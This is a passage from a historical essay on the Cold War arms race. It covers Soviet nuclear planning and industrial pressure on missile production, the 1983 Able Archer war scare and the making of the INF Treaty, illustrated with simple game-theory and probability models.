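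The Americans used a different test of success. Soviet planners counted a silo as destroyed if its missile could not be launched within hours. American planners wanted permanent damage visible by satellite, which was easier to achieve with explosions in the air. They therefore worried less about explosions on the ground and did not realise how vulnerable their silos looked from Moscow.

Many American analysts made the opposite mistake, taking Soviet silo hardening and mobile missiles as preparation for fighting and surviving a nuclear war, when their purpose was largely to let the Soviet Union retaliate. The analysts also overestimated the hardening. By American estimates, Soviet silos could withstand blast pressure of 5,000 pounds per square inch (psi), or even several times that. According to Podvig, only 24 per cent could withstand 1,500 psi in 1979, and 41 per cent could withstand no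 more than 150 psi. Moscow had taken weak American silos as evidence of aggression, and Washington took supposedly strong Soviet silos the same way, which is hard to explain unless each side already suspected the other.

### Planning to fire first in a war nobody could win

In June 1968 Yuri Mozzhorin, head of the main Soviet missile research institute, presented a study to a Defence Ministry council with the Defence Minister, Andrei Grechko, present. The study found that the Soviet Union could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first, and the ministry suppressed the conclusions.

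Four years later the General Staff showed the leadership the results of a simulated American attack that killed 80 million Soviet citizens and destroyed 85 per cent of the country's industry. Leonid Brezhnev then had to press a button to launch a practice counterstrike. Danilevich recalled that Brezhnev's hand trembled and he kept asking Grechko whether this was definitely an exercise. The planners later adjusted their models to give less frightening results.

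If these accounts are accurate, Team B was wrong to think that Soviet leaders expected to win. But the armed forces still planned for pre-emption, which meant striking first once they believed an American attack was coming. In the 1960s they saw little alternative, because early missiles took five or six hours to fuel and another two or three to fit with warheads, so most would have been destroyed before launch. Aleksei Kalashnikov, who worked on missile testing, calculated that after a full American attack the country could launch only 2 per cent of its missiles. The rocket forces' institute estimated 10 per cent. Grechko had also lived through the German surprise attack of 1941 and did not intend to wait for another.

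As launch times fell to about a minute and warning systems improved, Soviet leaders came to prefer launching while American missiles were still in the air. According to Danilevich, they had renounced pre-emption by 1980. Hines thinks the military never entirely gave it up. Burr and Savranskaya deny that pre-emption was ever official doctrine, and cite testimony that Premier Alexei Kosygin forbade even discussing it.

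They also point out that American war plans consistently included a pre-emptive option. The Soviet fear of a first strike therefore had some basis, though the United States meant to use that option on clear warning of a Soviet attack. Each country planned to fire first if it thought the other was about to. This is the most dangerous form of the security dilemma, and it can arise even when neither side wants conquest.

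### Superiority as a form of safety

Vitaly Tsygichko, an interviewee who had built models of nuclear war for military intelligence, admitted that Soviet political leaders sought superiority once they had reached parity in the early 1970s. He said they officially accepted parity only after 1985. Danilevich agreed, but added that the Americans had wanted superiority too.

Team B was right that Moscow sought superiority, and the American analysts who thought it had settled for parity were wrong. But Moscow's motive was less alarming than Team B supposed. Soviet strategists thought no balance was stable, because a technical advance could upset it at any time. They estimated that better accuracy and other improvements had tripled the effective power of the American arsenal by the early 1980s. They concluded that only clear superiority for one side would be stable, and they wanted the Soviet Union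 to have it.

This is almost exactly what Jervis meant by a deep security dilemma. It is evidence against the stag hunt, because a government that feels safe only when it is ahead ranks arming alone above mutual restraint (T > R). Like the American search for an advantage, it is not evidence of deadlock.

Podvig is more doubtful that Moscow was trying to get ahead. Around 1970, the Soviet Union planned to have 6,200 to 6,500 ICBM warheads by the early 1980s and then stop adding more. That was nearly three times the American total, but the United States had more long-range warheads overall, so the plan could count as an attempt to get ahead or to catch up.

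The plan also changes how SALT II should be judged. The MIRVed ICBMs that the treaty allowed could have carried about 6,150 warheads, close to the number Moscow had planned to deploy all along, so the treaty seemed to impose a real limit only when compared with American forecasts.

### Missiles that nobody had ordered

The interviewees said that a group of defence ministries and design bureaus, with powerful friends in the Central Committee, largely decided what to build. Western analysts had generally assumed that Soviet generals decided what they needed and that factories supplied it. The group's patron was Dmitry Ustinov, who had spent his career in the arms industry and became Defence Minister in 1976. One general said the armed forces had "been taken over by the enemy" when Ustinov was appointed.

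Katayev told Hines about a factory director who asked Ustinov to take a few dozen more missiles. Ustinov asked what he was supposed to do with them. The director replied, "How will we feed the workers?" and Ustinov took the missiles. An analyst for the rocket forces later wrote that, according to 1979 studies, there were ten times as many missiles in storage as the forces needed for alert duty. At one stage the Soviet Union had up to twelve types of ICBM in service. Kalashnikov proposed cutting the number to two or three, but Ustinov refused because jobs would be lost.

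The habit of pleasing every designer also affected strategy. In July 1969 fifty or sixty officials met near Yalta to choose between two new ICBMs. One carried six warheads, while the other carried four but was better protected. Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, argued that the real choice was between a force for striking first and a force for retaliation. The officials accepted his case for retaliation but put both missiles into production because Brezhnev disliked disappointing anyone.

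American analysts looked for a military purpose in the spare missiles, and an official estimate of 1983 treated them as a reserve for a long nuclear war with several exchanges. If the interviewees are right, many of the missiles were built to keep factories open. None of the standard readings of the arms race describes this well, because they assume that each government acts with a single purpose.

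Andrew Marshall, director of the Office of Net Assessment, sponsored the BDM study but was not entirely satisfied with it. Burr and Savranskaya report that in a September 1995 memorandum he noted that Hines had left BDM before finishing the work, and said he was not persuaded that industry had determined the size of the Soviet forces.

There are good reasons to treat this testimony with caution. Officers who had lost arguments with Ustinov had a strong incentive to blame him, and Grechko, a career soldier, had wanted as many missiles as he could get. Industry also made use of fear of the United States. Sergei Blagovolin, a researcher in Moscow, told Hines and colleagues that around 1971 he had worked on an estimate that the United States could build 50 nuclear submarines and 50,000 tanks a year within months of mobilising. Officials used that figure to justify Soviet programmes for years.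 In such a case nobody can neatly separate the threat from its use in selling weapons. But some of the strongest testimony came from Katayev and Ustinov's own aide, who had no obvious reason to embarrass the arms industry.

### Would Moscow have stopped if Washington had?

Hines concluded that if the United States had cut back its programmes, the Soviet Union would probably have carried on with its own. On that view, American misjudgements did little to speed up the race, because Soviet production hardly responded to anything Washington did. This is the strongest support for deadlock in the Soviet evidence, but it is Hines's judgement about a cutback that never happened.

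A small extension of the earlier games shows how much depends on the strength of industrial pressure. If arming brings an extra benefit b whatever the rival does, because it keeps factories busy and ministers satisfied, then the usual stag-hunt payoffs T and P both rise by b.

| Benefit of production (b) | R | T | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Stag hunt, trust threshold 0.50 |
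| 0.5 | 4 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1 | Stag hunt, trust threshold 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 2.5 | 4 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1 | Deadlock |

Slight industrial pressure only makes a government harder to reassure, but heavy pressure makes a bargain impossible. Stories about unwanted missiles show that there was some pressure (b was above zero), but not how much.

Katayev's figures suggest that the pressure to keep producing weapons had limits. The number of deployed Soviet ICBMs stayed at about 1,400 from 1976 to 1990. SALT restricted launchers but not missiles in storage, so the factories could keep producing missiles without breaking the agreement. Moscow may have been unwilling to stop producing missiles but quite willing to stop adding silos. Brezhnev also decided not to compete with the United States in large-scale missile defence, although doing so would have given industry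 a great deal of work. Georgy Kornienko, a former deputy foreign minister, gave Keldysh most of the credit for persuading him.

Most of the interviewees said that new Soviet technology, including MIRVs, followed American technology, while the number of weapons depended on domestic politics. On this account, Wohlstetter and Warnke were each right about half of the Soviet programme. Fewer American missiles would probably not have slowed Soviet production, but if Washington had held back from MIRVs, Moscow would have had less reason to develop its own.

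## Did the 1983 war scare bring a spiral close to war?

Nearly all the Soviet officials Hines interviewed said they had believed the United States was preparing a first strike. Some writers think this belief almost caused a war in November 1983, during Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise that rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons. Air & Space Forces Magazine called the episode "at least as dangerous" as the Cuban missile crisis. The historian Simon Miles argued in a 2020 article, *The War Scare That Wasn't*, that there was no near miss.

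Accounts of the war scare often fail to separate three claims, which have different implications for the spiral model. The first is that Soviet leaders feared American intentions in general, as the model would predict. The second is that this exercise alarmed them, which would mean that fear had begun to affect how they interpreted a routine event. The third, and most serious, is that they were ready to strike first, in which case the spiral could have ended in a war that neither side wanted.

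### From RYaN to Able Archer

In March 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, told its officers in a secret speech "not to miss the real risk of the outbreak of war". The National Security Archive (2018) published the text from Ukrainian KGB files. The effort that followed the speech became known as RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". In February 1983 KGB headquarters sent its stations abroad a list of things to watch. The list included sensible items, such as missile depots, but also very poor clues, such as the stocks in blood banks and the activities of church leaders.

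Andropov became Soviet leader in November 1982. The following spring, during a large exercise in the Pacific, US Navy aircraft made a mock bombing run over an island that both the Soviet Union and Japan claimed. In response, Andropov ordered Soviet forces to shoot down any aircraft that crossed the border again. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, killing all 269 people on board.

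On 26 September a new Soviet satellite system reported a mass launch of American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, decided at once that it was a false alarm, and the General Staff accepted his judgement. Meanwhile NATO was preparing to station new American missiles in Western Europe, and Andropov believed they could reach Soviet territory in about six minutes.

Able Archer, the last in a yearly series of NATO exercises called Autumn Forge, was a command-post exercise, in which headquarters staff practise sending and receiving orders. In the script, Soviet forces had invaded West Germany with chemical weapons, and NATO answered with a few nuclear strikes and then an all-out attack. Miles dates the exercise to 7–11 November. Some accounts say 2–11 November, but a letter reprinted in Unredacted's *Able Archer 83 Less Frightening Than Many Have Claimed* (2017) cites a US Air Force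 report to dispute those dates.

### Where the story came from

Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for British intelligence, later said that on 8 or 9 November he saw an urgent telegram from Moscow reporting an alert at American bases. He concluded that Moscow feared the exercise "marked the beginning of preparations for a nuclear first strike". His account became public in 1988, and most later accounts of a near miss depend on it. Nobody has found the telegram in the archives, and KGB officers then at the Washington embassy do not remember seeing it.

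The best American evidence comes from Leonard Perroots, then the intelligence chief of US Air Forces in Europe. During the exercise he learned of unusual activity among Soviet air units in East Germany. His commander asked whether to raise American readiness in response, and Perroots advised against it because he had too little evidence.

On 2 December the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, reported that the head of the Soviet air forces had put the whole 4th Air Army on alert, with "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". In *End of Tour Report Addendum*, a memorandum he wrote as he retired, Perroots (1989) said he was "uncertain what advice" he would have given if he had known this at the time.

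The memorandum prompted an investigation by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel outside the intelligence agencies. The board's February 1990 report stayed secret until the National Security Archive (2015) won its release. The board judged that the United States might have unintentionally put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". It called Perroots's restraint "fortuitous, if ill-informed", and it criticised a 1984 intelligence estimate for playing down the danger. The board had access to American files and interviewed American and British officials, so its report is strong evidence of what Western agencies saw but only indirect evidence of what Soviet leaders thought.

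The State Department published the Perroots memorandum in February 2021, in its official history of American foreign policy. Jones reported in *State Department Erases 15 Pages of Nuclear History* (Washington Post, November 2025) that the volume disappeared from the department's website in 2022 and returned in January 2025 without the memorandum and related pages. The department told Jones it had removed them because of his failed lawsuit to obtain the original. The judges had ruled only that the CIA need not release its copy. According to the National Security Archive (2025), the appeals court said nothing about withdrawing pages that were already public.

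The deletion sets a bad precedent for an official history, but it is not evidence of a near miss. Copies of the deleted pages are still online, and they include both the Perroots memorandum and one that sceptics cite.

### Did Soviet leaders fear the United States?

Much of the evidence for general fear comes from closed meetings, where Soviet leaders had no Western public to impress. Andropov repeated his instruction to the KGB in May 1981 with Brezhnev present. In October 1983 Dmitry Ustinov, the Defence Minister, told his Warsaw Pact colleagues that the new American missiles were meant for a "decapitation strike", an attack on the leadership. Vitaly Katayev, the Central Committee official whose notebooks recorded the accuracy of Soviet missiles, said his department regarded the early 1980s as "a pre-wartime period" and kept somebody on duty every night.

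Soviet leaders put on some of the fear as part of their campaign against the American missiles. An *Editorial Note* in Foreign Relations of the United States describes Soviet propaganda as fostering a "war scare" mentality, and *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles, 2021) quotes a senior Kremlin aide as admitting that "we scared our own people". Propaganda cannot explain secret orders to the KGB, although the KGB's chief also had an interest in making its work sound vital.

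The two camps even read the same remark differently. In July 1981 Andropov told the East German security minister, Erich Mielke, that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start" one. He thought Washington wanted enough superiority to declare checkmate without fighting. Miles takes the remark to mean that Andropov trusted American leaders to understand the risks. The National Security Archive prints the next sentence, which Miles leaves out: "Maybe I am wrong." On balance, the remark suggests that Andropov worried more about falling behind than about an imminent attack, but did not rule out an attack. That is close to what Jervis thought drove both sides from the mid-1960s.

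The clearest step in a spiral that year was the Soviet shooting down of the airliner. American ships and aircraft had been approaching the Soviet border to unsettle Moscow. According to an internal National Security Agency history, these actions "were calculated to induce paranoia, and they did". After Andropov's order to shoot, Soviet controllers mistook the airliner for an American reconnaissance plane, and the same history finds "no question" that the mistake was genuine. The Reagan administration insisted that the Soviets must have known what they were shooting at. Andropov then publicly accused Washington of staging a provocation and said recent events had ended any illusion that its policy might improve.

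Each government thus treated the other's mistake as malice, as the spiral model predicts. The episode killed 269 people, and Soviet memoirs and histories generally call it, rather than Able Archer, the most dangerous moment of the decade. But the Politburo also learned from it. According to research by the historian Mark Kramer that Miles cites, the Politburo decided on 24 November that Soviet forces would not shoot down the next foreign aircraft to stray across the border.

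### Did this exercise alarm them?

The advisory board thought RYaN was a major reason Able Archer frightened Moscow. In its instructions of February 1983, the KGB had warned that an attack might come "under the guise of maneuvers". Miles replies that RYaN barely existed yet. It was a project at a KGB research institute on using computers to combine many signs of war into one warning. Officials did not settle its final list of 292 indicators until 1986. About a month before the exercise, Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told the East Germans that "the central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken".

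That rules out the idea that a Soviet computer sounded the alarm, but RYaN could still feed rumours to Moscow without one. That October, Kryuchkov also told the East Germans that some agents abroad were already reporting on signs of war every two weeks. By Gordievsky's account, KGB stations had to pass on alarming information even when they did not believe it. Kramer thinks that KGB sources picked up rumours about the exercise and that Gordievsky misread a report of them, which would explain the telegram. Gordievsky later said that Soviet intelligence professionals did not take the warning system seriously.

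The 1983 exercise did have new features that might have worried an observer. A British intelligence report found that NATO had substantially changed its procedures and message formats for going from conventional to nuclear war. In earlier years the script started forces at general alert, but this time messages moved them up to it in stages, as they would in a real crisis. The advisory board added that some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. Earlier in Autumn Forge, 170 flights had brought 19,000 American soldiers to Europe under radio silence.

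Miles answers that Warsaw Pact officers knew roughly what to expect:

- An East German military paper laid out the script in advance and said it did not reflect NATO's real view of the international situation. The paper's title refers to a different exercise, but Miles says that Warsaw Pact analysts treated the two together. In any case, a paper written beforehand cannot show how anyone reacted to the new messages.
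- Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, reported no sign of preparations for war.
- Gelii Batenin, who worked on the Soviet General Staff, said that it monitored the hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear-release circuits and expected to recognise a real order.

Rupp's and Batenin's evidence is especially useful because it is about sources that could have told Moscow no attack was coming. Gordon Barrass, a former member of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, wrote that the Soviet observers "did not flinch, because they knew they were monitoring an exercise".

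The National Security Archive puts more weight on Ustinov's article in *Pravda* on 19 November, eight days after Able Archer ended. He wrote that NATO's exercises were "increasingly difficult to distinguish from a real deployment of armed forces". A restricted General Staff journal repeated the warning in February 1984. Ustinov sat on the Politburo, so the article is good evidence that the leadership was watching NATO exercises. It is weaker evidence of alarm at Able Archer, because the exercise he named was the much larger Autumn Forge, which involved 300,000 people. He was also writing for the public while Moscow was still campaigning against the American missiles.

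It is harder to establish what the leaders did in private. The surviving records of the Politburo's meetings on 15 and 24 November show discussions of the Supreme Soviet, the economy, East Germany and stray aircraft, but not of the exercise. The National Security Archive replies that Andropov was gravely ill and ran the country from his hospital bed, where he summoned ministers and generals. Miles answers that Andropov's bodyguards recalled no emergency visits during the exercise. He adds that the Politburo had met without Andropov on 2 September, the day after the airliner was lost, so it could handle a crisis in his absence. He also cites Mikhail Gorbachev, a Politburo member close to Andropov, who said the exercise never came up. This evidence makes a crisis meeting unlikely, though Andropov could have discussed the exercise with Ustinov without leaving a record.

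Senior officers mostly denied that there had been a scare. General Danilevich remembered great tension in 1983, but said nobody believed in an immediate threat of attack. Marshal Akhromeev called Gordievsky's story "self-serving falsifications". But he also told an interviewer that he did not remember the name Able Archer and had considered Autumn Forge one of NATO's most dangerous exercises. Some officers may therefore have denied the scare because they did not recognize the exercise's name. That cannot explain Danilevich's denial, which was not about a particular exercise.

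Both camps quote Viktor Yesin, who was on the staff of the Soviet rocket forces and is probably the most informative witness. He said he and his colleagues knew Able Archer was an exercise, but "couldn't fully eliminate the chance" of a real strike. His missiles went on combat alert, reports on the exercise arrived every six or eight hours, and the Chief of the General Staff, Nikolai Ogarkov, was in a protected command post at the height of the exercise. Yesin had served in Cuba in 1962 and thought the tension in 1983 was lower. If his memory is right, some commanders were worried enough to guard against a small risk of attack, but did not believe that war was coming.

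### Was anyone ready to strike first?

The evidence for this is much weaker. The advisory board wrote that some Soviet forces seemed to be preparing "to preempt or counterattack" a NATO strike. The answer depends on which of the two they were preparing to do, and that is hard to tell because aircrew who expect to retaliate make many of the same preparations as aircrew who expect to strike first.

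Miles argued in a 2021 article that the Soviet alert described in Perroots's memorandum amounted to aircraft being fitted with a jamming pod, which does not prove that they carried nuclear weapons. This is true of the aircraft in East Germany, but the article does not address the National Security Agency's report on the 4th Air Army, which explicitly mentioned nuclear preparations. Without the original intercepts, nobody outside the agencies can tell whether those preparations involved loading real weapons or were a drill.

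The sceptics' better argument is that the alert was too limited. According to the 1984 estimate, a government expecting a NATO attack would not have confined its alert to selected air units. Akhromeev likewise said there was no general alert. Some missile crews did raise their readiness, but their officers told them it was for the national holiday on 7 November. However, a government that saw a small risk of attack and did not want to provoke anyone might also have chosen a partial alert. In that case, the alert would be evidence of Soviet concern, but not of a plan to attack.

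Miles also points out that the alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise script moved to the use of nuclear weapons. Anyone who feared that the exercise hid a real strike should have been most afraid then. The timing may be less exact than this suggests, since elsewhere in the article Miles describes the whole period from 7 to 11 November as the part involving nuclear use. Even so, Soviet forces stood down two days before the exercise finished, which would be very odd if their commanders thought it might be cover for an attack.

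Miles makes a similar argument from the Petrov alarm six weeks earlier. If the General Staff had really expected an American attack, it would have questioned a duty officer who dismissed a warning of one. But there is another possible explanation, which Miles mentions in a footnote: Soviet officials had little confidence in their own technology. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the satellites would never miss a real attack. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that an alarm is genuine:

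| Chance of an attack that night | Chance of a false alarm that night | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 1% |

A calm officer with a reliable system and a frightened officer with an unreliable one would both dismiss the alarm, so Petrov's decision does not show how frightened the General Staff was. But the table shows how a spiral could lead to war by accident. When fear raises the expected chance of an attack from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the same alarm from a reliable system goes from almost certainly false to about as likely to be real as false.

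A government that saw a 50 per cent chance of being attacked would rarely have good reason to strike first. Suppose it puts its losses at 100 if it waits and the enemy attacks, 90 if it strikes first, and nothing if it waits and no attack comes. Striking first is then the better choice only if the government is more than 90 per cent sure of an attack. Soviet studies had shown that the Soviet Union could not win a nuclear war even by firing first, so the real threshold was probably very high. The National Security Archive, the main defender of the view that the war scare was real, accepts that there is no evidence of an "imminent" Soviet launch, but argues that the confrontation made war by miscalculation more likely.

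The most likely path to such a war was an American alert in response to the Soviet one. If Perroots had recommended an alert, Soviet commanders would have seen real American forces preparing in the middle of a simulated alert. CIA officials who reviewed his memorandum accepted that another officer in his position might have done so, with "serious escalatory consequences". Perroots did not recommend an alert, partly because he knew so little. By his own account, better intelligence about the 4th Air Army might have changed his advice, so more information could have made the situation more dangerous. Nobody knows how far the crisis would have escalated after two rounds of alerts.

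### Did the scare change Reagan's policy?

President Reagan met Secretary of State George Shultz on 16 November to discuss a channel to Moscow outside the bureaucracy, according to diary entries published by the National Security Archive. Two days later Reagan wrote that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that Washington ought to tell them nobody intended to attack them, without being soft on them. The spiral model recommends such reassurance.

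Given the timing, Able Archer was probably not the main cause. The National Security Agency did not report on the 4th Air Army until 2 December. Reagan called the events "really scary" only after he read a CIA memorandum dated 19 June 1984. Neither diary entry mentions the exercise.

Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, gave two accounts. In 1988 he played down Gordievsky's influence. He said Reagan had thought the Soviets were either paranoid or pretending to be afraid, and that Washington could ignore them either way. In 2009 he recalled that the Soviet reaction to Able Archer had been on Reagan's mind during a trip to Asia from 8 to 14 November, and that the two of them had discussed it several times. Reagan's diary is better evidence than either recollection, and it supports the later one only to the extent that it shows he took Soviet fear seriously.

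Reagan had other reasons as well. In October he had watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on a Kansas town, which left him "greatly depressed". He already wanted fewer nuclear weapons before he saw it. In the March 1983 speech in which he called the Soviet Union an "evil empire", he also looked forward to the total elimination of nuclear arsenals.

He did not change his weapons programmes either. The American missiles went to Europe, and work on missile defence continued. Some officials did become more careful about exercises. In March 1984, when some in Washington thought it wise to tell Moscow about nuclear exercises in advance, a senior CIA analyst circulated a memorandum about Soviet reactions to Able Archer. Colin Powell, then an aide to the Defense Secretary, warned that another exercise, Night Train 84, might look like "an intent for use of nuclear weapons".

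The larger change was in Reagan's view of Soviet fear. The advisory board later criticised American intelligence for assuming that, because Washington knew it would not start a war, the Kremlin must know it too. Acheson had made the same assumption about NATO in 1949. Reagan seems to have dropped this assumption by mid-November 1983, before he saw most of the evidence about Able Archer.

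## What made the INF Treaty possible?

In November 1983, even as Reagan began to worry about Soviet fears, Soviet negotiators walked out of talks on intermediate-range missiles because new American ones were arriving in Western Europe. Four years later the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty and agreed to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States would. Some scholars credit growing trust, while others think American weapons and Soviet economic weakness left Moscow little choice.

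### From the SS-20 to the walkout

In the second half of the 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads and a range of about 5,000 kilometres. It could reach Western Europe but not the continental United States, so the SALT limits did not cover it. In *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, Savranskaya and Blanton report Vitaly Katayev's recollection that a handful of officials in charge of defence and the arms industry decided to deploy the missile without expert advice, under pressure from missile designers and factories.

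NATO responded in December 1979 by deciding to deploy 572 American missiles in Western Europe from 1983 (108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles), while Washington offered Moscow talks on limiting such weapons. In November 1981 Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which NATO would cancel its deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped its SS-20s and older missiles of similar range. VOA (2019) attributes the idea to public opposition in Europe and a wish for the moral high ground. The proposal's drafters apparently expected Moscow to refuse. Moscow did, because it would have had to give up missiles already in the field in return for NATO cancelling missiles it had not yet deployed.

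The Pershing II alarmed Soviet leaders most. Gassert, Geiger and Wentker (2021), in *The INF Treaty of 1987*, report that Moscow put the missile's flight time at five to eight minutes, while NATO's experts put it at 15 to 20. They attribute the gap to weak Soviet warning systems, which needed about ten minutes to confirm a launch.

### Reykjavik

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. That August he stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same, but it kept testing. In January 1986 he proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000. Documents from the National Security Archive show that Reagan welcomed the plan, while many of his officials dismissed it as propaganda.

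The officials were partly right. The plan came from the Soviet General Staff under Marshal Akhromeev, and Savranskaya and Blanton cite Andrei Grachev, Gorbachev's spokesman and biographer, as saying that its drafters saw almost no chance the United States would accept it. If Washington did accept, the Soviet Union would keep its advantage in conventional forces. Gorbachev took the plan more seriously than its drafters did, and by adopting it he made it harder for his generals to oppose deep cuts.

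Reagan and Gorbachev met at Reykjavik in October 1986. Gorbachev offered to halve long-range nuclear forces and remove all intermediate-range missiles from Europe, and he dropped the demand to count British and French weapons. In return, he wanted both countries to stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years and confine work on space-based missile defences to laboratories. This would have restricted the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's programme to develop a defence against ballistic missiles. The two leaders came close to agreeing to abolish nuclear weapons, but Reagan would not accept the laboratory limit.

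Gorbachev feared that SDI could support a first strike. One of his advisers, Georgy Arbatov, told the American negotiator Paul Nitze that scrapping missiles while the United States tested defences would require "an exceptional level of trust", according to the National Security Archive (2006). Reagan and Gorbachev both seem to have ranked abolition first, as in a stag hunt. But a disarmed Soviet Union would have been in great danger if the United States had secretly kept some missiles behind a working shield. Because the payoff from disarming alone (S) was so low, the Soviet Union needed a very high level of trust to cooperate.

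### Untying the package

After Reykjavik, Moscow still insisted on settling intermediate-range missiles, long-range weapons and missile defence together. On 25 February 1987 Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest advisers, urged him to separate them. According to the summary published by the National Security Archive (2019), his main reasons concerned American politics. Yakovlev argued that the Iran–Contra scandal, over secret arms sales to Iran, had weakened Reagan and that the right wing of Reagan's party was strong, so Gorbachev needed a major new initiative if he wanted any agreements before Reagan left office. He added that the initiative would distract Europeans from the nuclear test planned for the next day, which would end the Soviet moratorium on testing.

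The Politburo agreed on 26 February. Andrei Gromyko, foreign minister from 1957 to 1985, suggested they "tear the SS-20s from the package", according to the National Security Archive's *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments*. By then Gorbachev was less afraid of SDI, partly because Soviet scientists doubted it would work.

The next concession caused more trouble. In April, Secretary of State George Shultz asked Moscow to include in the treaty the SS-23, a new mobile missile that the Soviet Union had tested to only 400 kilometres, below the treaty's 500-kilometre threshold. Gorbachev agreed while Akhromeev, who opposed the idea, was out of the room. The decision meant destroying 239 modern missiles, and the Defence Minister, Sergei Sokolov, called it a "state crime". In May a West German amateur pilot landed a small plane next to Red Square, which gave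 Gorbachev an excuse to replace Sokolov.

In Katayev's papers, Savranskaya and Blanton found an official Soviet note from October 1987 that gave the missile's actual range as up to 600 kilometres with a modification. Its drafters advised against telling the Americans. The concession was therefore less generous than it looked, and Soviet officials were still hiding facts from Washington two months before the treaty.

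### What the treaty required

| Missiles destroyed | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate range (1,000–5,500 km) | 889 | 677 |
| Shorter range (500–1,000 km) | 957 | 169 |
| **Total** | **1,846** | **846** |

The treaty came into force on 1 June 1988, and Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty* records that both countries had finished destroying the missiles it banned three years later. Inspectors checked the initial counts, watched the destruction, and permanently monitored the gates of one missile plant in each country. They could also visit listed sites at short notice, 20 times a year for the first three years, 15 times a year for the next five, and 10 times a year for the last five. In 1963 the test ban talks had stalled over whether to allow three visits a year or seven. The inspections ended in 2001. After that, according to RUSI's *The Role of Verification in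 the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Dispute*, each country had to rely on its own satellites and other national means.

A complete ban was easier to check than a ceiling, because finding even one banned missile would prove a violation. Inspection was also less dangerous for Moscow than it had been under Khrushchev. The Soviet Union now had a large second-strike force that the inspectors would not visit, and most of the secrets they might learn concerned missiles it was about to destroy.

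The unequal numbers matter because Soviet negotiators had traditionally insisted on equality. But the American missiles could hit the Soviet Union from Europe, while the Soviet ones threatened America's allies rather than its mainland. Gorbachev wrote in his memoirs that the treaty had "literally removed a pistol held to our head". A Soviet government that cared only about its own safety could have thought it worth giving up 1,846 missiles to eliminate 846 American ones.

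### When does a concession build trust?

Kydd (2000) developed a theory of costly signals and discussed Gorbachev's policy as an example. A costly signal is a concession that an aggressive state would not make because it would lose too much by it. Kydd's central result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

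A simplified model with invented numbers shows how this works. Moscow can make a concession before a more important decision about whether to cooperate. Washington matches the concession with probability p. If it does, it will trust Moscow in the later decision. Otherwise, both will arm. A security-seeking Moscow has stag-hunt payoffs (R = 4, T = 3, P = 2, S = 1), while an expansionist Moscow has prisoner's dilemma payoffs (T = 4, R = 3, P = 2, S = 1).

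Either type gets 2 from a race. If Washington trusts it, the security seeker gets 4 by cooperating and the expansionist gets 4 by betraying that trust. Winning trust is therefore worth 2 to either type, and a concession that wins it with probability p has an expected gain of 2p.

Let x be the weight of the concession relative to the later decision. An expansionist loses x by conceding, whether or not Washington matches it, because it gives up either T − R = 1 or P − S = 1. A security seeker loses only (1 − 2p)x on average, because it prefers to cooperate if Washington does. For p below one half, only a security seeker will make the concession if

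**2p < x ≤ 2p ÷ (1 − 2p).**

| Chance that Washington matches the concession (p) | An expansionist would fake any concession smaller than | A security seeker would risk nothing larger than |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.80 | 4.00 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.25 |

A concession must be large enough to convince a rival that a government wants peace, but a large one may be too risky even for a government that does. The range of useful concessions narrows as the rival becomes less likely to respond, so the most suspicious rivals have the least room for error in deciding how much to concede.

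**The testing moratorium** was probably too small a sacrifice to show that Soviet aims were not expansionist. A Soviet paper written before Reykjavik, introduced in Holloway's *The Soviet Preparation for Reykjavik*, warned that a lasting unilateral halt would give the United States military superiority. The Soviet Union had already postponed three tests for an X-ray laser weapon. But the paper also estimated that existing Soviet forces could stay effective for five to ten years without tests, so an expansionist government could also have paused testing for 18 months. In any case, Washington could not see these private calculations. In *The Dangers of Overselling the Mini-Summit*, Weinrod and Tsypkin (1986) judged that Gorbachev's attractively packaged policies had yielded "nothing of substance".

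**The INF Treaty** was a stronger signal. In a later book, Kydd called it the first important costly signal from Moscow. An aggressor would not willingly give up missiles that could intimidate Western Europe, or admit foreign inspectors. The signal was still not conclusive, because the Soviet Union kept a large army in Eastern Europe and long-range missiles that could hit the same cities, so an expansionist state that relied on its tanks might have signed too. Henry Kissinger had raised a similar objection to the Reykjavik proposals when he visited Moscow in February 1987.

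**The troop cuts** met much of that objection. In December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 men and withdraw six tank divisions and units trained to force river crossings from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. An invasion of Western Europe would have needed these forces, and Gorbachev did not make the cuts conditional on a Western response. The cuts also addressed the Soviet army's offensive posture, which Jervis thought had driven much of the American nuclear build-up. Margaret Thatcher had explained to Gorbachev in March 1987 how threatening that posture looked, and he repeated the point in the Politburo. Even so, the Bush administration spent its first months in 1989 reviewing whether to rely on Gorbachev.

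### Reform at home as a signal

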